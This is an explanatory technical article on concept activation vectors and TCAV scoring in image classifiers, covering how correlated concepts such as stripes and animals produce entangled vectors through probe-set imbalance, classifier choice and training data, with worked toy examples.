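# Entanglement of Correlated Concepts in Concept Activation Vectors

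## How a concept activation vector is made and scored

A concept activation vector (CAV, or concept vector) is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that stands for a concept people have a word for, such as "striped". Researchers use these vectors to test whether a trained model's decisions depend on the concept, for example whether an image classifier uses stripes to identify zebras. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced them along with a scoring procedure, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Older techniques mark the pixels that mattered to one prediction, but the reader has to guess what about those pixels mattered. Concept vectors let researchers explain predictions for a whole class of images in terms of a named concept, without retraining the model.

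Stripes and animals often appear in the same photographs. When two concepts occur together, their vectors can overlap, which is called entanglement. Importance credited to one concept may then belong to the other. How this happens depends on how analysts build the vector and what the score counts.

### From images to a vector

An image classifier processes a picture in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The list of numbers a layer produces for one input is that input's activation at that layer. In a convolutional network, a layer produces a grid of positions with several channels at each, and the analyst flattens this grid into a single list. For example, 14 by 14 positions with 512 channels make a list of 100,352 numbers. The activation is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction in the space specifies how to change all the numbers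 together.

None of the numbers is labelled "striped", so Kim and colleagues define the concept by example. The analyst gathers a probe set, which consists of photographs of striped things and a comparison set without the concept, usually random images. The concept need not be one of the model's classes, and the examples can come from outside its training data. For one experiment, 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that a typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled textures and objects, has about 50 examples, whereas random images are easy to obtain.

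Next the analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and fits a linear classifier, which separates the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept vector is the normal of that boundary, the direction at right angles to it that points towards the striped side. The original software defaults to a linear support vector machine, which places the boundary to leave a wide margin on both sides. Logistic regression is a common alternative.

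Suppose a layer produces only two numbers. Stripes raise the first number from 0 to 1, and an animal raises the second from 0 to 1. A picture of a zebra then gives (1, 1), a horse (0, 1), a striped shirt (1, 0) and a plain mug (0, 0). The probe set has 100 striped and 100 unstriped images, and half of each group show an animal. The boundary with the widest margin is at 0.5 on the first axis and does not depend on the second, so the vector for "striped" is (1, 0).

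### Sensitivity and the TCAV score

With the vector in hand, the analyst turns to the part of the network between the chosen layer and the output. Write $f(x)$ for the activation of image $x$, and $h_k$ for the function that turns an activation into the output for class $k$ (the raw class score, before any conversion into a probability). The sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ at image $x$ is the rate at which the class output changes when the activation moves a tiny step along the concept vector $v_C$:

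$$S_{C,k}(x)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{h_k\big(f(x)+\varepsilon v_C\big)-h_k\big(f(x)\big)}{\varepsilon}=\nabla h_k\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v_C$$

The gradient $\nabla h_k$ is the direction in which the class output rises fastest. The dot product multiplies the gradient and the concept vector entry by entry and adds up the results. Li notes in *Detecting Concepts* that the sign depends only on the angle between the two, and is positive below 90 degrees and negative above. A positive sensitivity means that a little more of whatever the vector encodes would raise the "zebra" output for this image.

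Two toy models can share the two-number layer. In the sum model, the zebra output is the first number plus the second. Its gradient is (1, 1) everywhere, so its sensitivity to "striped" is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. In the animal-only model, the zebra output is the second number alone, so the gradient is (0, 1) and the sensitivity to "striped" is 0. This is correct because the model doesn't use stripes.

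The TCAV score condenses the sensitivities of a whole class into one number. It is the fraction of the class's images $X_k$ whose sensitivity is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k}=\frac{\big|\{x\in X_k : S_{C,k}(x)>0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

If 40 of 50 zebra photographs have positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8. The score is the fraction of images with positive sensitivity, so an image with a barely positive sensitivity adds as much as one with a very large sensitivity. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that stripes supply 80% of the evidence for "zebra". In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) interpret scores near 1 as mostly positive influence, near 0.5 as neutral and near 0 as mostly negative, but they also note that a sensitivity of exactly zero counts the same as a negative one. The animal-only model thus gets a score of 0 for "striped", although stripes do not count against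 a zebra in that model.

*Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, in the documentation of the software library Captum, is a worked example on a real network. It uses 120 striped images, sets of 120 random images and 50 zebra photographs to examine three layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. (The code averages gradients along a path instead of taking a single one, but the logic is the same.) The score for "striped" is 1.0 in all three layers against one random set, and 0.98, 1.0 and 0.98 against another. The average size of the sensitivity varies much more, dropping from 2.20 to 1.08 in the middle layer when only the random set changes.

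A score of 0 or 1 can also arise because nothing non-linear follows the layer. Every image then has the same gradient, so a single vector can only score 0 or 1. This is true of both toy models and of the last layers of many real networks, which is why Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) leave those layers out in *Explaining Explainability*.

Any two sets of images yield a vector, even two random sets, so a high score has to be compared with a baseline. Kim and colleagues retrain the vector many times, typically 500, with new random images each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than its scatter would explain. Nicolson and colleagues compare the concept's scores directly with those of vectors made from pairs of random sets, which often average very close to 0.5. They use 30 vectors per concept and accept a difference only at a p-value below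 0.01. A single run is not enough because, in the animal-only model, one random sample may give the vector (1, 0.01) and the next (1, −0.01), which changes the score from 1 to 0. Wenkmann and Garreau find that the vector's variance shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of random images. Even with more images, the score can keep jumping between runs wherever the true sensitivity is zero.

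### Two kinds of vector, and how to compare them

The normal of a classifier's boundary is only one candidate for the concept's direction. Call it the classifier-weight vector, since its entries are the weights the classifier puts on the layer's numbers. The alternative needs no classifier. The analyst averages the activations of the images with the concept, averages those of the images without it, and subtracts:

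$$v_C=\bar a_{\text{with}}-\bar a_{\text{without}}$$

This is the mean-difference vector. In the invented probe set, the striped images average (1, 0.5) and the unstriped ones average (0, 0.5), so the difference is (1, 0), the same direction as before.

The classifier's vector can differ from the mean-difference vector. Suppose that lighting also moves both numbers together, so that within each group they have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. The group means do not change, so neither does the mean-difference vector. But a classifier can now do better by subtracting some of the second number from the first, which cancels part of the lighting effect. A standard least-squares classifier multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix, which here gives the direction (1, −0.5). The second weight is negative because it corrects for lighting, not because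 striped things have less animal in them.

How different are (1, 0) and (1, −0.5)? The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

where $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions, and the lengths drop out. Here the dot product is 1 and the lengths are 1 and about 1.12, so the cosine similarity is about 0.89, an angle of some 27 degrees. The toy vectors for "striped", (1, 0), and "animal", (0, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.

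The 27-degree difference is enough to give the animal-only model a sensitivity of −0.5 to "striped" along (1, −0.5), where the correct value is 0. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same effect in a two-dimensional experiment. They built their model to be insensitive to the concept. The mean-difference vector gave zero sensitivity throughout, but the sensitivity along the classifier-weight vector changed with the direction of the unrelated variation.

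Pahde and colleagues then tested real networks, using image sets in which they controlled the concept, for instance by adding a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions. They compared pairs of images that differ only in the concept to measure the direction in which it moves the activation. Across all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, and on three datasets, the mean-difference vector had the higher cosine similarity to this direction, while the classifier-weight vector was better at telling images with the concept from images without it. The similarity test somewhat favours the mean-difference vector, because the measured direction is itself a difference of activations. It is still the right test for TCAV, which is meant to measure the effect of changing the concept. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the classifier weights may be the better choice for detecting whether a concept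 is present in an image.

Cosine similarity can also compare a vector with a single activation. Kim and colleagues used it to sort images by their closeness to a concept, to check what the vector represented. When they sorted images of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes.

### Decodability and reliance

The procedure produces two easily confused numbers, the linear classifier's accuracy and the TCAV score. According to Schnoor and colleagues, accuracy on held-out images indicates whether the layer encodes the concept, while the sensitivities are supposed to indicate whether the prediction uses it.

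A concept's decodability is how well it can be predicted from a layer's activations. It depends only on that layer, not on later computation. Kim and colleagues measured it layer by layer and found that colours were easy to decode throughout the network, while objects and people became easier to decode in the higher layers. A model relies on a concept if changing the concept alone would change the model's output. The two toy models share the same layer, from which stripes can be decoded without error, but only the sum model relies on stripes. Repainting a zebra as a plain horse lowers the sum model's output from 2 to 1 and leaves the animal-only model's output at 1.

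A concept can therefore be perfectly decodable from a network that doesn't rely on it at all. Sensitivity is closer to a measure of reliance because it involves the rest of the network, but it is still the effect of an infinitesimal step along an estimated direction, not of changing the concept in the image. An experiment by Kim and colleagues provides some evidence that sensitivity can track reliance. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with the class name written into the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out approximately which cue each had come to depend on. For cabs, accuracy without captions showed that the networks depended mainly on the picture, and the score for the picture concept was high. For cucumbers, both that score and the accuracy without captions rose as the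 captions became less reliable. These results are encouraging, but they cover only four networks and two reported classes. The experimenters also made the test easier by shuffling all the other pixels when they built the caption vectors, so that little besides the caption could affect them.

Most probe sets lack this protection. Li describes a run on another classifier, InceptionV3, with 50 images per set and ten random sets, in which "striped" and "zigzagged" both pass the significance test for "zebra" and "dotted" does not. The usual interpretation, that zigzags help the model recognise zebras, assumes that the vector labelled "zigzagged" fully encodes zigzags and encodes nothing else. Nicolson and colleagues make the general point that naming a vector after its probe set assumes the name completely and accurately describes what the vector encodes. The random-set test does not check this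 assumption, because it only compares the vector with meaningless ones. The assumption holds in the invented example because animals appear in exactly half of the striped images and half of the unstriped ones. Photographs gathered by searching for "striped" may well lack that balance.

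## What it means for two concepts to be entangled

Researchers use "entangled" in two technical senses. In the first, two concepts are entangled if the vector for one also ranks images by the other. In the second, they are entangled if their vectors point in similar directions. The two senses often agree, but concepts can be entangled in one sense and not the other, and neither definition explains why the concepts overlap.

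### Two definitions

Nicolson and colleagues define entanglement by ranking. They call the vector for concept 1 entangled with concept 2 if every image with concept 2 has a larger dot product with that vector than every image without concept 2:

$$a_2^{+}\cdot v_1 \;>\; a_2^{-}\cdot v_1\qquad\text{for every pair } a_2^{+},\,a_2^{-}$$

Here $a_2^{+}$ is the activation of an image with concept 2 and $a_2^{-}$ is that of an image without it. Real data will rarely meet this condition, because a single exception breaks it. Concept vectors don't even rank images by their own concept without exceptions. Nicolson and colleagues mention that the classifiers used to find these vectors typically reach 80–95% accuracy.

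In practice they plotted the dot products of images with concept 2 alongside those of random images and looked for a shift. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures this shift as the probability that a randomly chosen image with concept 2 scores higher on vector 1 than a randomly chosen image without it, counting ties as half. A value of 1 meets the strict condition, 0.5 means that the vector does not rank concept 2 at all, and 0 means that it ranks concept 2 in reverse. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) uses AUROC to check how well a vector ranks its own concept. Computing it for a different concept gives a graded form of the ranking definition.

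Erogullari and colleagues call two concepts entangled if their vectors have similar orientations, as measured by cosine similarity. An example is "beard" and "necktie" in a collection of celebrity photographs, where both appear mostly on men. Opposite directions also count, because a concept's orthogonality score is one minus its average absolute cosine similarity with all the others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the angle matters in practice because moving the activation along one feature direction also changes the other unless the two are orthogonal.

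The toy layer shows how the definitions can disagree. With a skewed probe set of 80 zebras, 20 striped shirts, 20 horses and 80 mugs, the widest-margin vectors are still (1, 0) for "striped" and (0, 1) for "animal". Their cosine is 0, so the concepts are not entangled under the angle definition. But 80% of the animals score 1 on the "striped" vector and 80% of the other images score 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.8. The vector has no animal component, so animals score highly on it only because most animals in this set have stripes. On a balanced set, the AUROC falls to 0.5.

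An example of the opposite disagreement needs a third number in the layer, for brightness. Suppose the analyst compares bright striped shirts, at (1, 0, 1), with dark mugs, at (0, 0, 0), and then compares bright horses, at (0, 1, 1), with the same mugs. The vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with a cosine of 0.5. But on a balanced test set of equally bright pictures, the "striped" vector ranks animals at chance level. The two vectors share only the contrast with dark mugs. Something like this may have happened with the skin-lesion images of Nicolson and colleagues. When they used lesions without any vascular structures as the comparison set for both "regular" and "irregular vascular structures", each of these opposed concepts had the other as one of its closest neighbours. They suspect that the shared comparison set was the cause, because the pattern disappeared when they used random images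 instead.

Ranking can also be asymmetric, unlike the angle between two vectors. If the vectors were (1, 1) for "striped" and (0, 1) for "animal", their cosine would be 0.71. On a balanced set, the "striped" vector would rank animals with an AUROC of 0.875, while the "animal" vector would rank stripes at 0.5.

### Four facts under one word

Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements, a synthetic data set in which each image shows four coloured, textured shapes. In the first version, all combinations were equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, and in the third, red and triangle never occurred apart. The cosine similarity between the concept vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, it was close to the similarity of a concept with itself.

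It is tempting to conclude that the networks had learned to encode red and triangle together. But the probe images showed only combinations that each version allowed, so they changed along with the training images. The experiment cannot tell which change moved the vectors. At least four different facts could be meant by calling the two concepts entangled:

- The concepts occur together in the probe set.
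- The network encodes them along overlapping directions.
- The two estimated vectors overlap.
- The model's output uses both concepts.

Each can hold without the next.

Co-occurrence in the probe set does not imply an overlap in the network, because the analyst usually collects the probe set after training has ended. The toy layer still encodes stripes in one number and animals in the other, however many zebras the probe set contains. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the danger of confusing the two on a skin-cancer classifier. They inserted an artificial microscope lens into the images used to audit the network, but never into its training images, and raised the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94 over nine audit sets. The importance that a linear probe (a classifier scored on how well it decodes a concept) assigned to the lens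 rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts. The scores from two kinds of concept vector stayed high and drifted up and down. The network was the same each time, so the probe's rising score was partly a measurement of the audit data.

Two estimated concept vectors can also be orthogonal when the network encodes the concepts along overlapping directions. Suppose that stripes move the activation by (1, 0) and an animal moves it by (0.6, 0.8), so the two directions have a cosine of 0.6. Mean-difference vectors computed from 50 zebras, 100 striped shirts, 100 horses and 50 mugs are about (0.8, −0.27) for "striped" and (0.27, 0.8) for "animal", which have a cosine of 0. The dataset has few zebras, so the two concepts are negatively correlated in it, and this correlation exactly cancels the overlap in the network's encoding.

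Overlapping vectors also do not mean that the output uses both concepts. From the skewed set of 80 zebras, the mean-difference vectors are (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1), with a cosine of 0.88, but the output of the animal-only model still depends on animals alone. Nicolson and colleagues report a similar case from the version of Elements in which only triangles can be red. For the class "striped triangles", "red" received a high TCAV score although the class is not defined by colour. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with a striped triangle, so they consider it unlikely that the network used red. That seems reasonable, but perfect accuracy shows only that the network does not need red. A small contribution from red could leave every classification unchanged. Recolouring a triangle and changing nothing else would be a more direct test.

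The output can also use both concepts when nothing overlaps at all, as in the sum model with a balanced probe set.

### Hard cases

Every zebra is striped, so a clean "striped" vector will rank zebras above most other images. If one in ten of the other images is striped, the AUROC for "zebra" along the clean vector (1, 0) is 0.95. This is severe entanglement by the graded definition, but the vector still represents "striped" correctly, because stripes are part of what a zebra is. A better test compares zebras only with other striped images. Along (1, 0), zebras and striped shirts tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Along the skewed vector (1, 0.6), every zebra scores 1.6 and every shirt scores 1, so the AUROC is 1 and the test detects the animal component.

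Textures pose a related problem, since no photograph can show stripes without a surface. But the surface can vary. A probe set of striped awnings, shirts, wallpaper and zebras has little in common besides stripes, so a varied set can largely make up for the lack of isolated examples. The same is true of objects that usually appear in a particular setting. In an image classifier that Nicolson and colleagues examined, the vectors closest to "sidewalk" were those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of their hedge photographs showed a hedge beside a path or road. Hedges also grow in fields, so more varied photographs could reduce this overlap.

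Blue and sky are harder to separate, and it is less clear that they should be separated. Nicolson and colleagues hold that the two are inherently linked and should not be treated as independent. An analyst could remove blue from the "sky" vector by collecting grey, orange and black skies, which would help with some questions, such as whether a classifier still recognises a sky at sunset. But the resulting vector would poorly describe the ordinary concept of sky, which includes its link to blue. Blueness is good evidence of sky, even though it is not part of the definition.

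In Elements each shape has exactly one colour, and the colour vectors have negative cosines with one another. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the "red" vector also means "not blue" and "not green", and they attribute this to how the network encodes colours that exclude each other. The subtraction that produces a mean-difference vector would give the same pattern by itself. Suppose that a network gives each of $k$ equally common colours its own direction, all of the same length and at right angles. Each colour's vector is then its own direction minus the average of the others, and any two of these vectors have the cosine

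$$\cos(v_i,v_j)=-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

The formula gives −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. Consistent with this, Nicolson and colleagues found weaker negative associations with six colours than with three, although their vectors come from classifiers, so the formula is only a guide. Because each shape has only one colour, "not blue" is a correct reading of the "red" vector here, but this doesn't prove that the network itself represents red and blue as opposites. The same vector could mislead on a flag that is both red and blue. In the celebrity photographs, Erogullari and colleagues found opposed vectors for "mustache" and "makeup", although only custom keeps people from having both.

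When two concepts always occur together, no analysis of the existing images can separate them. If the toy probe set contains only zebras and mugs, both vectors are (1, 1) and their cosine is 1. The sum model and the animal-only model then both have positive sensitivity to either label. It is still possible to determine which concepts a model relies on, but this requires a kind of image that the data did not contain. A single photograph of a striped shirt is enough to distinguish the two models, since the sum model outputs 1 and the animal-only model outputs 0.

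### Correlation and superposition

Two directions can also overlap because a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A layer with 100 dimensions has space for only 100 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks use this space when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. Each active feature then looks like a slight activation of others. This effect is called interference, and a later non-linear step can filter much of it out. An "animal" direction might therefore overlap with a "clock" direction even though the concepts are unrelated.

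The association between the concepts, rather than superposition, must explain the red triangle result. Nicolson and colleagues note that their networks had more neurons than features and that the features were not sparse.

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues tended to keep correlated features apart. In one experiment, a network had to store two groups of ten features each in ten dimensions, and the features in each group always occurred together. The network gave features within a group nearly perpendicular directions, so the unavoidable overlap fell between groups. This reduced the harm from interference, which is worst between features that are active at the same time. When there was less room, correlated features got neighboring directions. When there was room for only one of a correlated pair $a$ and $b$, the network stored the combination $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and dropped the difference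 between them. Features that never occurred together got opposite directions.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that overlap can be useful when the correlations come from real text. They trained networks to compress a record of which of 10,000 words occur in a passage and then reconstruct it. "December" and "Christmas" received overlapping directions, so the presence of one helped to reconstruct the other. For "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained it. The months formed a circle in calendar order, matching how often they occur together. Words clustered by meaning when the network had 200 dimensions and less so with 800, but the clusters returned when training penalised large weights. This qualifies the earlier result more than it contradicts it. In the text data, a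 small number of shared patterns account for much of which words occur, and a network with limited dimensions or a penalty on large weights can reuse those patterns to represent the words with fewer dimensions and smaller weights.

Retraining a network can partly test which kind of overlap it has. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the pattern of cosines between classes across sets of ten networks trained under the same conditions. The agreement between networks was only about 0.17 when inputs were uncorrelated, since the classes that overlapped were largely arbitrary. It was between 0.80 and 0.92 when inputs were correlated across all classes. When inputs were correlated only in pairs, it was 0.47 in the smallest networks and about 0.25 in the larger ones. So an overlap that recurs across training runs suggests correlation, but an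 overlap that varies does not rule it out. The analyst has to balance the probe set first, because a skewed probe set will introduce its own overlap in every network.

### When an overlap is an error

Erogullari and colleagues treat overlap as a defect to remove. Their main evidence comes from changing images. When they added the "necktie" vector to an image generator's internal representation, the faces gained neckties but also moustaches and eyeglasses. Anyone who wants to change one thing at a time has good reason to call that an error. People who hold this view often assume that concepts vary independently in the world. For example, *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) models images as the product of independent factors such as hair colour, pose and lighting. If concepts do vary independently, a vector that mixes two of them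 has failed to isolate either. The assumption is more plausible for neckties and eyeglasses than for sky and blue.

The opposing view is that overlap between two concept vectors can reflect how the model represents the concepts. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024), which studies vectors between handwritten digits, makes the general point that we should expect similar concepts to be entangled to some extent. The best support for this view comes from Prieto and colleagues, who knew the true features and could read each one's direction from the network's weights, without a probe set that might have distorted it. If a network represents "December" and "Christmas" with similar directions, perpendicular vectors for the two would misdescribe the network.

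The two views are partly about different things, and the four facts help to tell them apart. An overlap is an error when it appears in the estimated vectors but not in the network, as with (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1) in the toy layer. Such an overlap should shrink when the analyst balances the probe set or compares pairs of images that differ in only one concept. An overlap that remains after these checks is more likely to reflect how the network represents the concepts.

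An accurate description of a network can still be misleading about the world. In some word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, taking "programmer", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a result near "homemaker". The embeddings do contain this overlap between gender and profession, and it reflects the text they were built from, but gender is not part of what a programmer is. An overlap also doesn't show which concept is responsible for a prediction. Suppose stripes move the activation by (1, 0) and animals move it by (0.6, 0.8). A model whose output depends only on the second number responds to animals and not to stripes. A model whose output depends only on the first number responds to both, whether or not stripes are relevant to its task.

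## Why concepts that occur together get overlapping vectors

Co-occurrence can make two concept vectors overlap through the probe set or through the network's training data. If most of the striped images in the probe set show animals, the average activation for stripes is partly an average activation for animals. If stripes and animals occurred together in the training images, the network itself may encode them along similar directions. The probe-set effect follows from arithmetic, but the training effect depends on the network, and the evidence for it is more mixed.

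### Leakage from the probe set

Suppose that each concept present in an image adds its own fixed direction to the activation:

$$a = a_0 + t_1u_1 + t_2u_2 + \varepsilon$$

Here $t_1$ is 1 if the image contains concept 1 and 0 otherwise, and $t_2$ is defined the same way for concept 2. The network's directions for the two concepts are $u_1$ and $u_2$, $a_0$ is the typical activation of an image with neither concept, and $\varepsilon$ is noise from everything else that varies between images. Prieto and colleagues call the assumption that activations are approximately sums of this kind the linear representation hypothesis. It holds by construction in the small networks they trained on text, but it is an approximation for an image classifier.

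To get the mean-difference vector for concept 1, the analyst subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. Concept 1 adds $u_1$ to every image in one group and to none in the other, so the difference contains $u_1$ in full. Concept 2 adds $u_2$ to some images in each group, so the difference contains $u_2$ only to the extent that concept 2 is more common in one of them. Noise unrelated to concept 1 averages out. The result is

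$$v_1 = u_1 + d\,u_2,\qquad d = P(t_2=1\mid t_1=1)-P(t_2=1\mid t_1=0)$$

where $d$ is the share of concept-1 examples that contain concept 2, minus that share among the non-examples.

Take an invented probe set of 80 images for the two-number layer, in which $u_1=(1,0)$ for stripes and $u_2=(0,1)$ for animals:

| | Animal | No animal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Not striped | 10 | 30 | 40 |

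Animals appear in 0.75 of the striped images and 0.25 of the others, so $d=0.5$ and the "striped" vector is (1, 0.5). By the same calculation, the "animal" vector is (0.5, 1). Their dot product is 1 and each has a length of $\sqrt{1.25}$, so the cosine is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The two concepts are at right angles in the network, but the estimated vectors are only 37 degrees apart. A model that uses only the animal concept will therefore have a positive sensitivity to "striped".

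When $u_1$ and $u_2$ are perpendicular and equally long, and $d$ is the same for both concepts, the cosine is

$$\cos(v_1,v_2)=\frac{2d}{1+d^2}$$

Small imbalances therefore produce more overlap than one might expect, because each vector tilts towards the other. A $d$ of 0.1 gives a cosine of 0.20, and a $d$ of 0.25 gives 0.47. Chance alone can produce a $d$ of 0.1. If an analyst draws 40 striped and 40 unstriped images from a source in which half of each kind show animals, $d$ has a standard deviation of about 0.11. Larger samples reduce this chance imbalance but not a systematic one. With 80,000 images in the proportions of the table, the "striped" vector is still (1, 0.5).

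Pahde and colleagues proved that noise leaves the mean-difference vector unchanged on average if the noise is independent of the concept label. A correlated concept violates this condition, so the term $d\,u_2$ does not cancel, and the proof does not rule out overlap. They name the separation of correlated concept directions as a topic for future research.

Two correlated concepts can leak into each other's vectors by different amounts. Erogullari and colleagues built a data set of celebrity faces in which a white box appeared in 50% of the images with an artificial timestamp and 10% of those without. The "timestamp" vector should therefore contain 0.4 of the box direction, and their heatmap for this vector did highlight the box as well as the timestamp. The "box" vector should contain less of the timestamp direction, because timestamps are rare even among images with a box. The researchers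 put timestamps on 40% of the blonde faces and 0.5% of the others, so if a tenth of the faces were blonde, $d$ would be only about 0.16 for the "box" vector. Under the same assumption, $d$ for blonde hair in the "timestamp" vector would be about 0.84, which is larger than the 0.4 for the box.

The overlap also depends on how far each concept moves the activation. Suppose that an animal moves it four times as far as stripes do, so that $u_2=(0,4)$. The "striped" vector from the same 80 images is then (1, 2). Its cosine is 0.45 with the true stripe direction and 0.89 with the animal direction, so the vector labelled "striped" mostly represents animals. Weak concepts that occur with strong ones are the most affected. This may often happen in medical images. Nicolson and colleagues' concept classifiers for skin lesions were 80–90% accurate for rulers, dark corners and dark borders, but only 60–75%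 accurate for the clinical features that a dermatologist would look for. Accuracy does not directly measure the length of $u$, but a concept that is hard to detect probably moves the activation less, relative to the noise.

With more than two concepts, the vector contains a term for each of them, $v_1=u_1+\sum_j d_ju_j$. These include concepts that nobody has labelled, such as the grass under the zebras. The coefficient $d_j$ is negative if concept $j$ is rarer among the examples than among the non-examples. Blond hair and neckties rarely appear together in the celebrity photographs, and Erogullari and colleagues found that the heatmap for each concept showed negative relevance in the other's region.

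### Why classifier weights leak differently

A classifier-weight vector learned from the same 80 images can overlap much less with the correlated concept. Without noise, the vector is (1, 0), as it was for the skewed probe set of zebras and mugs.

With noise, the first number is an unreliable guide to stripes, and the presence of an animal becomes useful evidence, since three-quarters of the animals in this set are striped. A classifier that tries to make as few errors as possible will use that evidence. To see how much, suppose that the two concepts have equal variance and correlation $r$, and that each number carries independent noise of the same size. Let $s$ be the noise variance divided by the concept variance. A least-squares classifier multiplies the covariances between the numbers and the label by the inverse of the numbers' own covariance matrix. Up to a scale factor,

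$$w_1=\begin{pmatrix}1+s & r\\ r & 1+s\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ r\end{pmatrix}\;\propto\;\begin{pmatrix}1+s-r^2\\ s\,r\end{pmatrix}$$

The leaked share is the second weight divided by the first:

$$\ell=\frac{s\,r}{1+s-r^2}$$

In the running example $r$ is 0.5, the same as $d$, because each concept appears in half of the images. The leak then depends on the noise as follows:

| Noise-to-concept variance ratio $s$ | Leaked share | Cosine of the two classifier-weight vectors |
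|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Noise dominates | 0.50 | 0.80 |

At $s=1$ the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, half the distance between an image with the concept and one without. As the noise grows, the leak approaches $r$, and the direction of the classifier-weight vector approaches that of the mean-difference vector.

We can also see this by starting from the mean-difference vector, (1, 0.5). Within both the striped and unstriped groups, the second number varies a great deal because some images show animals and others don't. A least-squares classifier gives less weight to a number that varies within the groups, so it shrinks the second entry. When noise makes both numbers vary widely, the difference in how much they vary hardly matters, and the shrinkage disappears.

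Regularization, which penalises large weights, can bring the leak back even when the activations are free of noise. In ridge regression, one of the standard classifiers that Pahde and colleagues compare, the penalty enters the calculation in the same place as the noise variance, so a strong penalty has the same effect on the direction as a lot of noise. Two analysts using the same images and layer could get different cosines because their software had different default penalties.

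The formula is only a rough guide to real layers, where the noise has thousands of dimensions and is unlikely to be the same size in all of them. Noise that moves both numbers together, like the lighting in the earlier example, tilts the classifier-weight vector even when the probe set is balanced. So a smaller leak from co-occurrence does not make the vector more accurate overall.

### Overlap learned in training

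So far, the network has represented stripes and animals separately, and the overlap has come from how the vectors are estimated. But a network trained on few examples of one concept without the other may not have learned to distinguish them.

*Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) was an early controlled study of this. It examined networks that learn to name the concepts in an image. Such a network is the first stage of a concept bottleneck model, which predicts a list of labelled concepts and then classifies the image from that list alone. The study used photographs of 200 bird species, German traffic signs, and computer-generated scenes with two to four solid shapes.

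The generated scenes gave the clearest results, because the experimenters could vary how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) appeared together, then test the network on scenes where the two were uncorrelated. Accuracy for the torus stayed high throughout, while accuracy for the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at lower correlations when there was less training data. When the two shapes always occurred together in training, the network scored 99.5% on the torus and 43.1% on the icosphere, because it had learned the easier shape and used it to predict the other. After training on cubes and spheres that always occurred together, the network scored 66% on cubes and 78% on spheres, so it had learned neither properly.

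Correlation between two concepts could also lower accuracy for other concepts. When cubes always came with cones, accuracy fell to 45% for cubes and to 81% for cylinders, although cylinders were not correlated with either shape. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that cubes and cylinders normally share visual features, which the network no longer learned. Training a separate network for each concept largely removed this side effect.

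The photographs gave weaker evidence for the same conclusion. For strongly correlated bird attributes, accuracy was lower on images with only one of the two than on images with both or neither. In one example, the network still predicted attributes of a bird's bill with high confidence after the experimenters had removed the bill from the picture. For the digits 1 and 2 on speed-limit signs, erasing the 1 barely changed either prediction, but erasing the 2 changed both. The speed-limit result varied a lot between training runs, and Heidemann and colleagues suspect that in some runs the network relied on other features altogether.

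These experiments show that correlated training data can make a network's output for one concept depend on another. But they measure the accuracy of outputs, not the angles between directions in a hidden layer. A layer might still encode icospheres even if the "icosphere" output makes little use of that information. The networks were also trained to predict the concepts using concept labels, whereas an ordinary zebra classifier is trained without them.

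More recent work on the directions themselves shows that correlation in training doesn't always make them overlap. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress and reconstruct 12 artificial features arranged in a ring, with neighbours positively correlated. They kept the correlations the same and changed only the number of dimensions available to the network. With fewer than six dimensions, the network reproduced the ring, so neighbouring features got similar directions. With six to ten, it placed the features in opposite pairs. With twelve, the directions were close to perpendicular.

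A penalty on large weights also encourages overlap, because overlap can greatly reduce the penalty. Storing 10,000 words separately requires a direction of about unit length for each word, so the squared weights sum to roughly 10,000. If the network stores only 200 shared patterns of co-occurrence, the sum is about 200. The effect varies within a network, however. As Prieto and colleagues gave their text networks more dimensions, the names of the months became nearly perpendicular while the Roman numerals still overlapped.

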